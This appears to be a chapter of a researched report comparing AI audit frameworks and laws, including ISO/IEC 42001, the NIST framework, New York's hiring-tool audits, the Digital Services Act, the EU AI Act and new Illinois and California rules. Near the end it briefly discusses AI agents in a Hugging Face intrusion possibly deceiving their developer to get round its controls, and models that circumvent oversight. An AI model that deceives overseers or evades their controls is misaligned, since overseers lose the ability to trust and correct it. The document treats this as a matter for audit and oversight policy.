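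The certificate must include a statement that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. NABCB's checklist also notes that this kind of audit is not a legal compliance audit. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, the certificate doesn't grade the auditors' confidence. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside the assistant's chat window could easily miss all three limits.

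Certifying a product is a separate activity with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO (2025) explains that a certifier can build ISO/IEC 42006 into a wider scheme for AI products. Such a scheme would still need requirements for the assistant itself, including a limit on false confirmations and a test to measure them.

### Joint audits with security and privacy

ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, and ISO/IEC 27701 covers the management of personal data. Each has its own certificate. ISO/IEC management standards share clause numbers, headings and basic terms, so an auditor can compare the bank's risk assessments under these two standards and the AI standard clause by clause.

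Organisations used to certify privacy as an extension of information security. NABCB's *News Updates May 2026* (2026) reports that the board has introduced standalone accreditation for ISO/IEC 27701, so organisations in India can now have privacy certified separately. This makes privacy certification available to more organisations, but it also makes it easier for different auditors to examine security and privacy without sharing their findings.

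Suppose the security team's file says that the cloud firm keeps the assistant's conversations for 12 months so that staff can investigate intrusions, but the privacy team's file says they will be deleted after 60 days. The AI team's impact assessment rates the harm from a leak as low, based on the 60-day limit. A security auditor would find the 12-month logs. A privacy auditor who checks only the bank's own databases would find that the text is deleted on time, and an AI auditor would find a complete impact assessment. All three could pass the bank, but a joint team with all three files should notice that the retention periods conflict.

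A joint audit is less likely to reveal technical side effects. If adding privacy noise makes the credit model less accurate for minority applicants, none of the three files will show it unless someone has measured accuracy by group. The three scopes may also differ. A security certificate might cover only the bank's data centre, while the assistant runs on the cloud firm's servers. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring the bank's risk assessment to include services partly outside the certified scope, such as shared computer systems and outsourced work. The auditors should therefore compare the scopes first.

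Combining audits must not reduce their quality, and the AI findings must be easy to identify in the report. But under NABCB's checklist, the leader of a combined audit need only have in-depth knowledge of one of the standards and an awareness of the others. A bank that buys a joint audit should ask which team member knows which standard, and when the team will discuss its findings.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

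The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Under Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

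The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The other characteristics of trustworthy AI depend on validity and reliability, since a credit model that can't predict default is of little use even if it is fair and protects privacy.

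The evidence consists mainly of test results and records of decisions. For safety, NIST wants an organisation to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Test conditions should be similar to those of actual use. The organisation must also document any risks it will not or cannot measure, which gives an auditor a useful list of gaps. At the end, the organisation has its own records rather than a certificate, but an auditor can use the outcomes as criteria and report on them.

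NIST has also matched its outcomes to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but these matches can be loose. For example, one NIST outcome calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. NIST pairs it with ISO/IEC guidance on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. The bank could assess those effects thoughtfully without ever measuring whether the assistant works less well for customers writing in a second language. A match means only that two documents deal with the same subject, so an auditor can't assume that satisfying one satisfies the other.

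On interfaces between properties, the framework warns that dealing with each characteristic separately won't make a system trustworthy. One of its examples is that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect fairness. Privacy noise causes the same problem for small groups of borrowers. Under the framework, the organisation decides how to handle such trade-offs, but should be open about the decision and able to justify it. For interfaces between parties, the framework's outcomes include controls for components from other companies and a plan for when a high-risk one fails. Such a plan could have helped Belo, the Argentine firm that suddenly lost access to Claude.

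The framework's content may change. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect outcomes such as the one on demographic diversity among the people who map a system's risks. A revision could also reword the material on fairness testing, though the recommendation doesn't mention it. Auditors who take criteria from the framework should state which version they used.

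### The EU expert group's seven requirements

The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describe the seven requirements:

- Human oversight: people can step in and change the system's decisions.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is dependable, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
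- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and is open about who can use it.
- Transparency: people can understand and trace the system's decisions.
- Fairness: the system avoids discrimination and is accessible to everyone.
- Wider well-being: the system benefits society and the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress when it goes wrong.

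After a pilot, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements for trustworthy AI into a self-assessment list in July 2020. An organisation answers questions about its own AI system, such as whether people can intervene in its decisions. The criteria come from ethical principles, but the organisation chooses what evidence to consult, and no outsider has to check the completed questionnaire. The list is therefore useful for preparing for an audit but does not adequately replace one.

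The answers are also hard to compare. McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications to see how people measure the seven requirements and found a well-developed set of measures only for fairness. The bank could answer the fairness questions with refusal rates but would have to answer many of the others in words.

The requirements place security under technical robustness and safety. A bank that follows this grouping is more likely to discuss security and safety together, which would have helped on the Saturday night when one team wanted to switch the assistant off and the other wanted to keep it running. But a single answer to "is it robust and safe?" can hide a disagreement between the teams.

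The expert group went further than NIST on trade-offs. Its guidelines treat them as part of accountability and call for the organisation to acknowledge them, evaluate the risk to ethical principles and keep the decision under review. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation shouldn't go ahead with the system in that form. This is one of the few places where a framework specifies when an organisation should stop, although it doesn't specify who decides what is ethically acceptable.

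### Frameworks for public and internal auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. Its practices fall under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to ask and procedures for gathering evidence, so the framework is closer to an auditor's working manual than the NIST framework is. Auditors take their criteria from these practices and from the laws and policies that apply to the agency, and they present their results in an audit report.

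Its guidance on performance is especially useful for auditing interfaces. Auditors first assess each component, including those that aren't AI models, and then the whole system. For the bank's assistant, this means testing the login check, the language model and the safety filter separately and then together. Testing them together could reveal that a change in the model's writing style has made the filter less effective. The framework is less useful when the components belong to companies that won't give the auditor access.

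The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2024. The framework builds on the three lines model and covers governance, management and internal audit. Internal auditors use it to plan their work, take most of the specific criteria from the organisation's own policies and legal duties, and report to the board. They can follow a problem across departments, which makes the framework suitable for finding duties that two teams each believe the other is handling. They can examine suppliers only if the organisation's contracts allow it.

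### European standards for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act both call for a management system, but for different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly to pursue its own objectives. The EU asked CEN and CENELEC to write a separate standard to help developers meet the Act's requirements.

The result is EN 18286, a quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as intended mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. Of the bank's two systems, only the credit model fits this description, so the bank might run it under the European standard and the assistant under ISO/IEC 42001. It would then need to enter any fault affecting both systems, such as a stolen administrator password, in both sets of records.

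CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the European Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That publication makes EN 18286 a harmonised standard, so a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

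Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May, when CEN sent it to its members for comment. There has also been a draft of the bias standard, prEN 18283. A quality management audit can check that the bank's staff follow a method for assessing risk, but for now the bank has to choose that method without a final European standard.

CEN has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and CEN's *Information technology* (2026) records a Slovenian edition in May. The "EN" in the standard's new name could mislead buyers, because adoption alone doesn't give it the legal status that EN 18286 gained in October.

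The European Ombudsman has called for more transparency around the bodies that write these standards. This matters to auditors as well as campaigners, because an auditor who doesn't know why a committee chose a requirement will find it harder to apply to a case the committee didn't foresee.

### The frameworks compared

The table shows how each framework deals with the six properties. "Own criteria" means that the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

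| Framework | Transparency | Accountability | Safety | Security | Ethics, including fairness | Privacy | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Information for users | Named roles, and managers accept the remaining risk | Own criteria | Own criteria | Impact assessment | Impact assessment | Processes for suppliers, but no required test for side effects |
| ISO/IEC 27001 with 27701 | Information about the use of personal data | Named roles | Only where a security or privacy failure causes harm | Main subject | Little | Main subject | A joint audit can compare them with the AI standard |
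| NIST framework | Examine and document the risks | Examine the risks, and leaders answer for decisions | Show that risk is within tolerance and the system can fail safely | Evaluate and document | Evaluate and document | Examine and document | Explains trade-offs and calls for plans in case suppliers fail |
| EU expert group | Separate requirement | Separate requirement | Shared with security | Shared with safety | Requirements on fairness and on society | Shared with data governance | No system without an acceptable trade-off |
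| GAO | Information about the system's design and limits | Named roles | Performance tests | Part of the data practices | Tests for bias | Part of the data practices | Tests components separately and together |
| IIA | Set by the audit plan | The three lines | Set by the audit plan | Set by the audit plan | Set by the audit plan | Set by the audit plan | Follows problems between teams, and to suppliers if contracts allow |

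All of the frameworks cover interfaces to some extent, but mostly by having organisations assign roles, document supplier risks or explain a choice. Only GAO's separate tests of the parts and the whole system come close to directly checking whether the parts work together. None of the frameworks includes a requirement that a team improving one property retest the others.

### Two audits of the assistant

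Suppose the bank tightens its limit on false card-blocking confirmations to 0.5%. Under its procedure, staff have 30 days to retest the assistant after the language-model company announces a change. The company announced a new model 20 days ago, and staff have not tested it yet. One auditor examines the bank under ISO/IEC 42001, and another uses the NIST outcomes.

The ISO/IEC auditor finds a clear procedure, a named person responsible for the retest and ten days still to go, so she records conformity. The NIST auditor looks for evidence that the assistant that customers are using today is within the bank's tolerance, and finds none. She sends the assistant 400 test requests and receives 12 false confirmations, a rate of 3%, which is six times the limit.

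The two audits could differ on other points as well:

| What the auditors find | Under ISO/IEC 42001 | Under the NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is live, and the 30-day deadline for testing it hasn't passed | Conformity, unless the auditor judges the deadline too long to be effective | No evidence that the current system is safe |
| The impact assessment discusses customers who write in a second language, but nobody has measured how well the assistant serves them | Probably conformity | Fairness not evaluated |
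| The risk assessment covers the loss of the language model, and managers have accepted the risk without a backup plan | Probably conformity | A gap, if the bank classes the model as high-risk |
| Staff handle incidents well, but the statement of applicability leaves out a control without giving a reason | Nonconformity | Probably no gap |

The last row shows why the NIST audit isn't simply the stricter of the two. The missing reason could be more than a clerical problem, because the bank may be relying on one experienced manager to handle incidents well. If she leaves, her replacement will have no record of why the control was missing or what she did instead.

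A strict ISO/IEC auditor might object to the 30-day deadline because a false confirmation can cost a customer money within hours. The bank can avoid relying on a strict auditor by writing into its own AI policy the NIST outcomes and a rule that staff must test a new model before customers use it. In Stage 2, the auditor has to confirm that an organisation follows its own policies, so the untested model would then also be a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001.

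## Laws that require AI audits and what those audits have shown

The bank can choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. But if it used software to screen job applicants for a branch in New York City, the law there would require an audit of that software. Most laws on AI audits are too new to have led to any, but New York City's law and the EU's Digital Services Act already have.

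### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

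The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get its impact ratio. If the tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city can fine an employer that skips the audit, the summary or the notices. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

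Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. They work for Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the bank interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25. An earlier version of the rules compared average scores, which can miss the same problem if men's scores are widely spread and women's cluster in the middle.

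The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. The rules also allow an employer that has never used a tool to rely on an audit based on other employers' data. The bank could therefore publish a good result based on no data about its own applicants.

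### What happened in New York

Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers from a job applicant's point of view. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

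These figures can't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which of the others used a tool the law covers. The title refers to this problem, because finding nothing is consistent with both compliance and violation. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* explains that employers essentially decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. If the bank's recruiters gave the score the same weight as an interview, the bank could conclude it needed no audit.

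Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This may mean that most hiring tools treat groups roughly equally. It may also mean that employers with bad results stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general because employers with bad results can easily avoid publishing them.

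The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed. The city's complaint line also correctly routed only three of the staff's 12 test calls.

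The department had received only two complaints in two years. This low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool rejected them, and complaints may not reach the right office. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

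Most of these faults would have weakened an audit law whether it covered fairness, privacy, security or any other property. Employers had too much discretion over whether the law applied to them, and the department's staff reviewed audits badly. Neither problem arose mainly from a conflict between fairness and privacy or security. The department could have trained its reviewers and fixed its complaint line without involving an employer or a software vendor.

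The audit's narrow scope causes a separate problem. *The argument for holistic AI audits* imagines an employer whose tool favours one group until someone adjusts the scores to make the results look balanced. Adjusting scores on the basis of race or sex is illegal under the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991, but the audit would miss it because it examines only the results, not how the tool produced them. The audit also doesn't cover how well the tool predicts job performance, or whether the vendor protects applicants' video interviews from theft.

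### The yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act takes almost the opposite approach to New York's. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether a platform has assessed and reduced the risks it poses to society, and whether it has met its duties on matters such as transparency and user appeals. These duties touch on safety, privacy and discrimination, but *The argument for holistic AI audits* classifies these audits as governance audits because they focus on a platform's controls and procedures.

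The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be independent, so it can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't make its fee depend on the result and can't stay for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission and a national regulator receive the report, and the public gets a version from which the platform may remove confidential material. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. If the Commission establishes a breach, it can fine the platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but a bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a fine.

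Large accounting and consulting firms conducted most of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. For example, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion. Failing a single obligation is enough for a negative opinion, so a platform with one serious gap in its advertising records could receive the same opinion as one that had neglected most of its duties. Readers therefore need the auditor's conclusion on each obligation to judge how well a platform complied.

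Critics object most to the audit criteria. The Act requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but doesn't define how effective they must be, so platforms supply many of the benchmarks that auditors use to test them. *The argument for holistic AI audits* adds that without suitable baselines, it is hard to judge objectively whether a platform has become safer from one year to the next.

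Suppose a video platform promises to stop recommending self-harm videos to teenagers. The auditor finds a written policy, trained moderators and a quarterly review, and reaches a positive conclusion. If nobody has measured how many teenagers still receive such recommendations, the safeguards may be well intended but ineffective. Covering many properties hasn't solved this problem, because an auditor can examine the paperwork for all of them without measuring any results. New York's auditors have the numbers but not the process behind them, so each regime could adopt part of the other's approach.

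### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which developers must complete before they sell a system or start using it. The procedure depends on the type of system:

- **Most uses on the Act's high-risk list**, including credit scoring, hiring and education: the developer assesses its own system.
- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition: the developer can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for this work.
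- **AI in products that already fall under EU safety law**, such as medical devices: the developer follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

For the credit model, the bank would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It would also check the technical documentation against the Act's rules, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and confirm that staff developed and monitor the model as documented. The bank would then sign a declaration of conformity and register the model in an EU database. Authorities can request the documentation, but an applicant who is refused credit can't. A developer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

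This isn't an audit in the usual sense, because the people who built the model can also assess it. The bank could ask its internal auditors to assess it instead, which would at least separate the two jobs, but the Act doesn't require that. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) considers a draft American scheme with compulsory outside assessment more demanding than the EU's reliance on self-declaration. That contrast is accurate for credit scoring but overstated for biometric systems and medical devices.

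Nobody knows yet how well self-assessment will work, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Outside evaluations in the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the models behind systems like the bank's assistant. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and many have signed a voluntary 2025 code of practice that explains how. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

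Under the code, a developer should test such a model internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer has to account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

The results go into a report for the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The code requires tests for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The outside evaluators test a model and its safeguards but don't have to interview staff or examine how the company makes decisions, so their work covers less than the organisational audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

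### Illinois: the first required audits of frontier developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire a third party to audit them every year. A company that develops a highly capable model with less computing power is exempt, because the threshold is based on training computation rather than capability.

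The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls in detail. The developer therefore largely sets the criteria for its own audit. If it commits in its framework to outside tests for any model that passes a certain danger threshold, the auditor can check that the tests took place, but the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the threshold was too high.

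The rules on access are fairly strong. The auditor must receive everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a finding if the developer disputes it.

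To protect independence, the law bans the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

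Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe its reasons where it can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. But the law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. Unlike METR's agreement with Anthropic, the Illinois law gives auditors no right to comment publicly on whether a redaction is justified, and it lets developers bind them to confidentiality.

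A bad report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. Failing to obtain an audit or to follow the framework is a violation, but only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts these at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped one might save money in the first year, though it would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

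### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) directs a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can offer or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors register by describing their services, qualifications and methods, not by passing a licensing exam. The state publishes what they submit with a statement that it doesn't endorse the auditors.

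The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't evaluate a system it helped design or operate, and can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. Auditors can't negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them accept a job as soon as they finish.

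The auditor's report must describe any gaps in evidence or access and anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reporting and independence by following their profession's standards.

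The second law is about designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must develop the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028, with help from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO must show technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from the control of the company it assesses. Each year it reports to the state on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft that included a new state commission and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for safety, but the commission and the two levels were later dropped.

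The law explicitly doesn't require a company to use an IVO. A company might still want to, because if someone sues it over harm from its AI system, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant evidence, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Giving audits this limited weight seems a sensible compromise, since automatic protection would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient auditor.

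Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs. Its questions include whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The bill, HB 797, passed one chamber by 84 votes to 14 and the other by 40 to none, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs.

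### Federal bills and their effect on the states

Congress could replace much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Dunne explains that under the draft, a federal body would license IVOs to audit the development of large models. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to be transparent and undergo third-party audits.

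The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" concerning frontier transparency, third-party audits or incident reports. On a plain reading, that would include the Illinois audit duty. The bill hadn't advanced by 10 September, when MLex (2026) reviewed its progress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill.

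The Illinois law lets officials recognise a federal regime with equivalent or stricter requirements for outside audits and incident reports. Developers can then comply with that regime instead, which would spare them two sets of audits. This provision would be of little use if Congress overrode the state law without enacting comparable requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California laws but want national standards. OpenAI argues that the federal government is better placed to set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The argument is reasonable where sensitive information is concerned, although national rules could be weaker than the state rules they replace.

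### What the laws leave out

The table compares the duties. "Nobody" means that the law itself doesn't require any company to have an audit.

| Law | Who must have an audit or assessment | Who carries it out | Main properties | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use covered hiring tools | An independent auditor | Fairness by race and sex | The public gets a summary | Fines for a missing audit or notice, but no required action on a bad ratio |
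| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | A firm that the platform chooses | Transparency, accountability and safety, mainly through procedures | Regulators, and the public in redacted form | A formal reply to recommendations, and possible fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Developers of high-risk systems | Often the developer itself | Safety, security, transparency, accountability and bias in data | Authorities on request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
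| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Safety and security | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Investigation and possible fines under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party that the developer chooses | Safety, security and accountability for catastrophic risk | The state and the public, in redacted form | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
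| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | Registered auditors and designated IVOs | Whatever the audit concerns | The audited company | Auditors can lose their registration or designation |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Not yet decided | Prevention of injury and property damage | Legislators receive the study | Nothing |

Fairness and privacy are the main omissions from the frontier laws, which also have no separate requirements on ethics. An Illinois auditor could find that the language-model company had fully complied even though its model exposed personal data and gave worse answers to customers writing in a second language. The security requirement is narrow, since the framework has to cover the protection of unreleased model weights but not of users' conversations.

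Safety also has a narrow meaning in Illinois, where a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that encouraged 40 people in separate conversations to harm themselves would fall outside this definition.

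The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how high these thresholds are. As far as is publicly known, it killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count as a "critical safety incident" in Illinois only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The audit might still have been useful, because a framework has to cover risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. The auditor would therefore have asked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures when the warnings appeared in May and June.

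None of the frontier laws requires an audit of the companies that build products on these models. Legislators had good reasons to begin with catastrophic risks at a few large companies. The Illinois auditor would examine the language-model company but not the bank or its cloud firm, and wouldn't have to check whether the bank received notice of a changed model. The bank's managers therefore shouldn't treat their supplier's audit as evidence about the assistant.

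### Are there enough auditors?

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, objects that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Professional bodies spent decades writing the standards for financial audits, and frontier AI has no comparable standards.

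Business groups made a similar case in California. BSA, which represents software companies, told MLex that the state was creating an audit regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" and warned that without clear standards it would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology has no such interest, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which supports outside assessment, also describes doing it effectively as an unsolved technical and policy challenge. Evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

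Supporters reply with the example of financial auditing. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, told the same hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". History gives this some support, because the legal duty to audit came before the organised profession. Parliament required audited company accounts in 1844, but the main institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales received its royal charter only in 1880. The same history suggests that AI audits may be poor for the first few decades.

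The more recent Local Law 144 suggests that a legal requirement alone isn't enough to create a trustworthy auditing profession. The law created demand for bias audits, and firms began to sell them. But employers could avoid the requirement, the city rarely checked whether they complied, and the law left auditors to settle basic questions of method.

Frontier audits may need a manageable number of people. METR's embedded team has six researchers, and its first study took eleven weeks, or at most 66 person-weeks. Doing that much work every year for ten developers would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time staff. A full compliance audit would take more, since METR studied only how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but even five times as many people would be a small profession. The harder task is to find people who understand frontier models, know how to audit an organisation and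 don't depend on the companies for their income or their next job.

Lawmakers have responded to the shortage in different ways. The EU let most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, at least at first, citing the limited experience of outside certifiers. The code of practice excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator. Illinois requires the audits but gave companies and auditors almost 18 months to prepare, while California is writing rules for auditors first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, warns that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

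The objection supports phasing in the requirements rather than postponing them all. Auditors can already check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised and gave named staff the power to act. They are much less able to judge whether a model would escape human control. Illinois's law mainly requires the first kind of check, so its audits are more feasible than the objection implies, but they provide less assurance about safety than the law's title suggests.

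The timing could still cause trouble because Illinois audits begin in January 2028, the same month as California's deadline for IVO criteria and a year before California's registry has to open. The registry will cover audits of compliance with California law, so an auditor working only under the Illinois law may never need to register. Illinois has no registry and no procedure for disqualifying a careless auditor. Its Attorney General could begin by comparing the required methods sections of the first reports to see whether auditors who reached the same conclusion did roughly the same work.
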